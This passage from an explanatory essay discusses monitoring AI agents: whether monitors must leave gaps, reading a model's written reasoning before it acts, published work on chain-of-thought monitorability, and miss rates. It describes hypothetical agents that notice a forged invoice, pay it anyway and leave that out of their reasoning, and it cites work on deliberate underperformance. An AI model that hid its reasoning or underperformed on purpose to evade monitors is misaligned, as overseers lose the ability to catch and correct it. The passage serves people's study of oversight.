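One can also argue that monitors are inadequate because of the world they operate in. An agent and its monitor both have limited resources, so together they can represent only situations that some program could list. According to this argument, if the world can carry out any computation, no program can list exactly the situations that may arise, so there must be some situation that neither the agent nor the monitor can represent. Adding another monitor would leave the same kind of gap.

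The last step doesn't follow without a further assumption. Even if no program can list a set exactly, one may be able to list a larger set that contains it. For example, no program can list exactly the programs that never stop, but it is easy to list all programs, which include them. A monitor can also work in situations that nobody has represented. The $10,000 block checks only the amount, so it works for a product that nobody has invented yet just as it does for paper. The argument is more persuasive when the monitor has to judge consequences, because that requires some understanding of the situation.

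### Reading the reasoning before the action

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it acts, a monitor that reads the text may detect a problem before any harm occurs. If the purchasing agent writes that a letterhead looks wrong but that it will pay anyway, the monitor can hold the payment, and the supervisor doesn't have to wait 14 days for paper that isn't coming. The monitor might also catch a forged cleaning invoice, which would leave no trace later.

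In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a position paper on this method, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argued that models need to write out their reasoning for some difficult tasks because the text serves as working memory, so a plan for a complicated harmful action may appear in it. They also called this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because further training could make the text less readable or less closely related to what the model does, and future models might reason without producing text. They recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning and consider the results when deciding how to train and deploy the model.

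OpenAI researchers published such measurements in December 2025, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The results concern 2025 models, so they can't establish how readable later models' reasoning is. They also come from evaluations, where the researchers knew what they were looking for.

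A clean record of reasoning is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. The agent might notice a forgery and pay it anyway without writing down that it noticed, and a monitor that reads only the text would classify it the same way as an agent that was fooled. Training a model against the monitor weakens the evidence further, as it does with a probe. A developer can avoid that by using the monitor only to observe.

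How much a missed case matters depends on whether the system gets another chance to do harm. Suppose a monitor missed 36% of forged payments, the highest miss rate in Li and colleagues' experiment on deliberate underperformance. If its errors were independent, it would miss five in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so it would soon catch an agent that kept paying forgeries. If the errors came from a shared blind spot, the monitor could miss all five for the same reason it missed the first. And if the first payment emptied the account, later checks would come too late, and the monitor would still have had a 36% chance of missing that payment.
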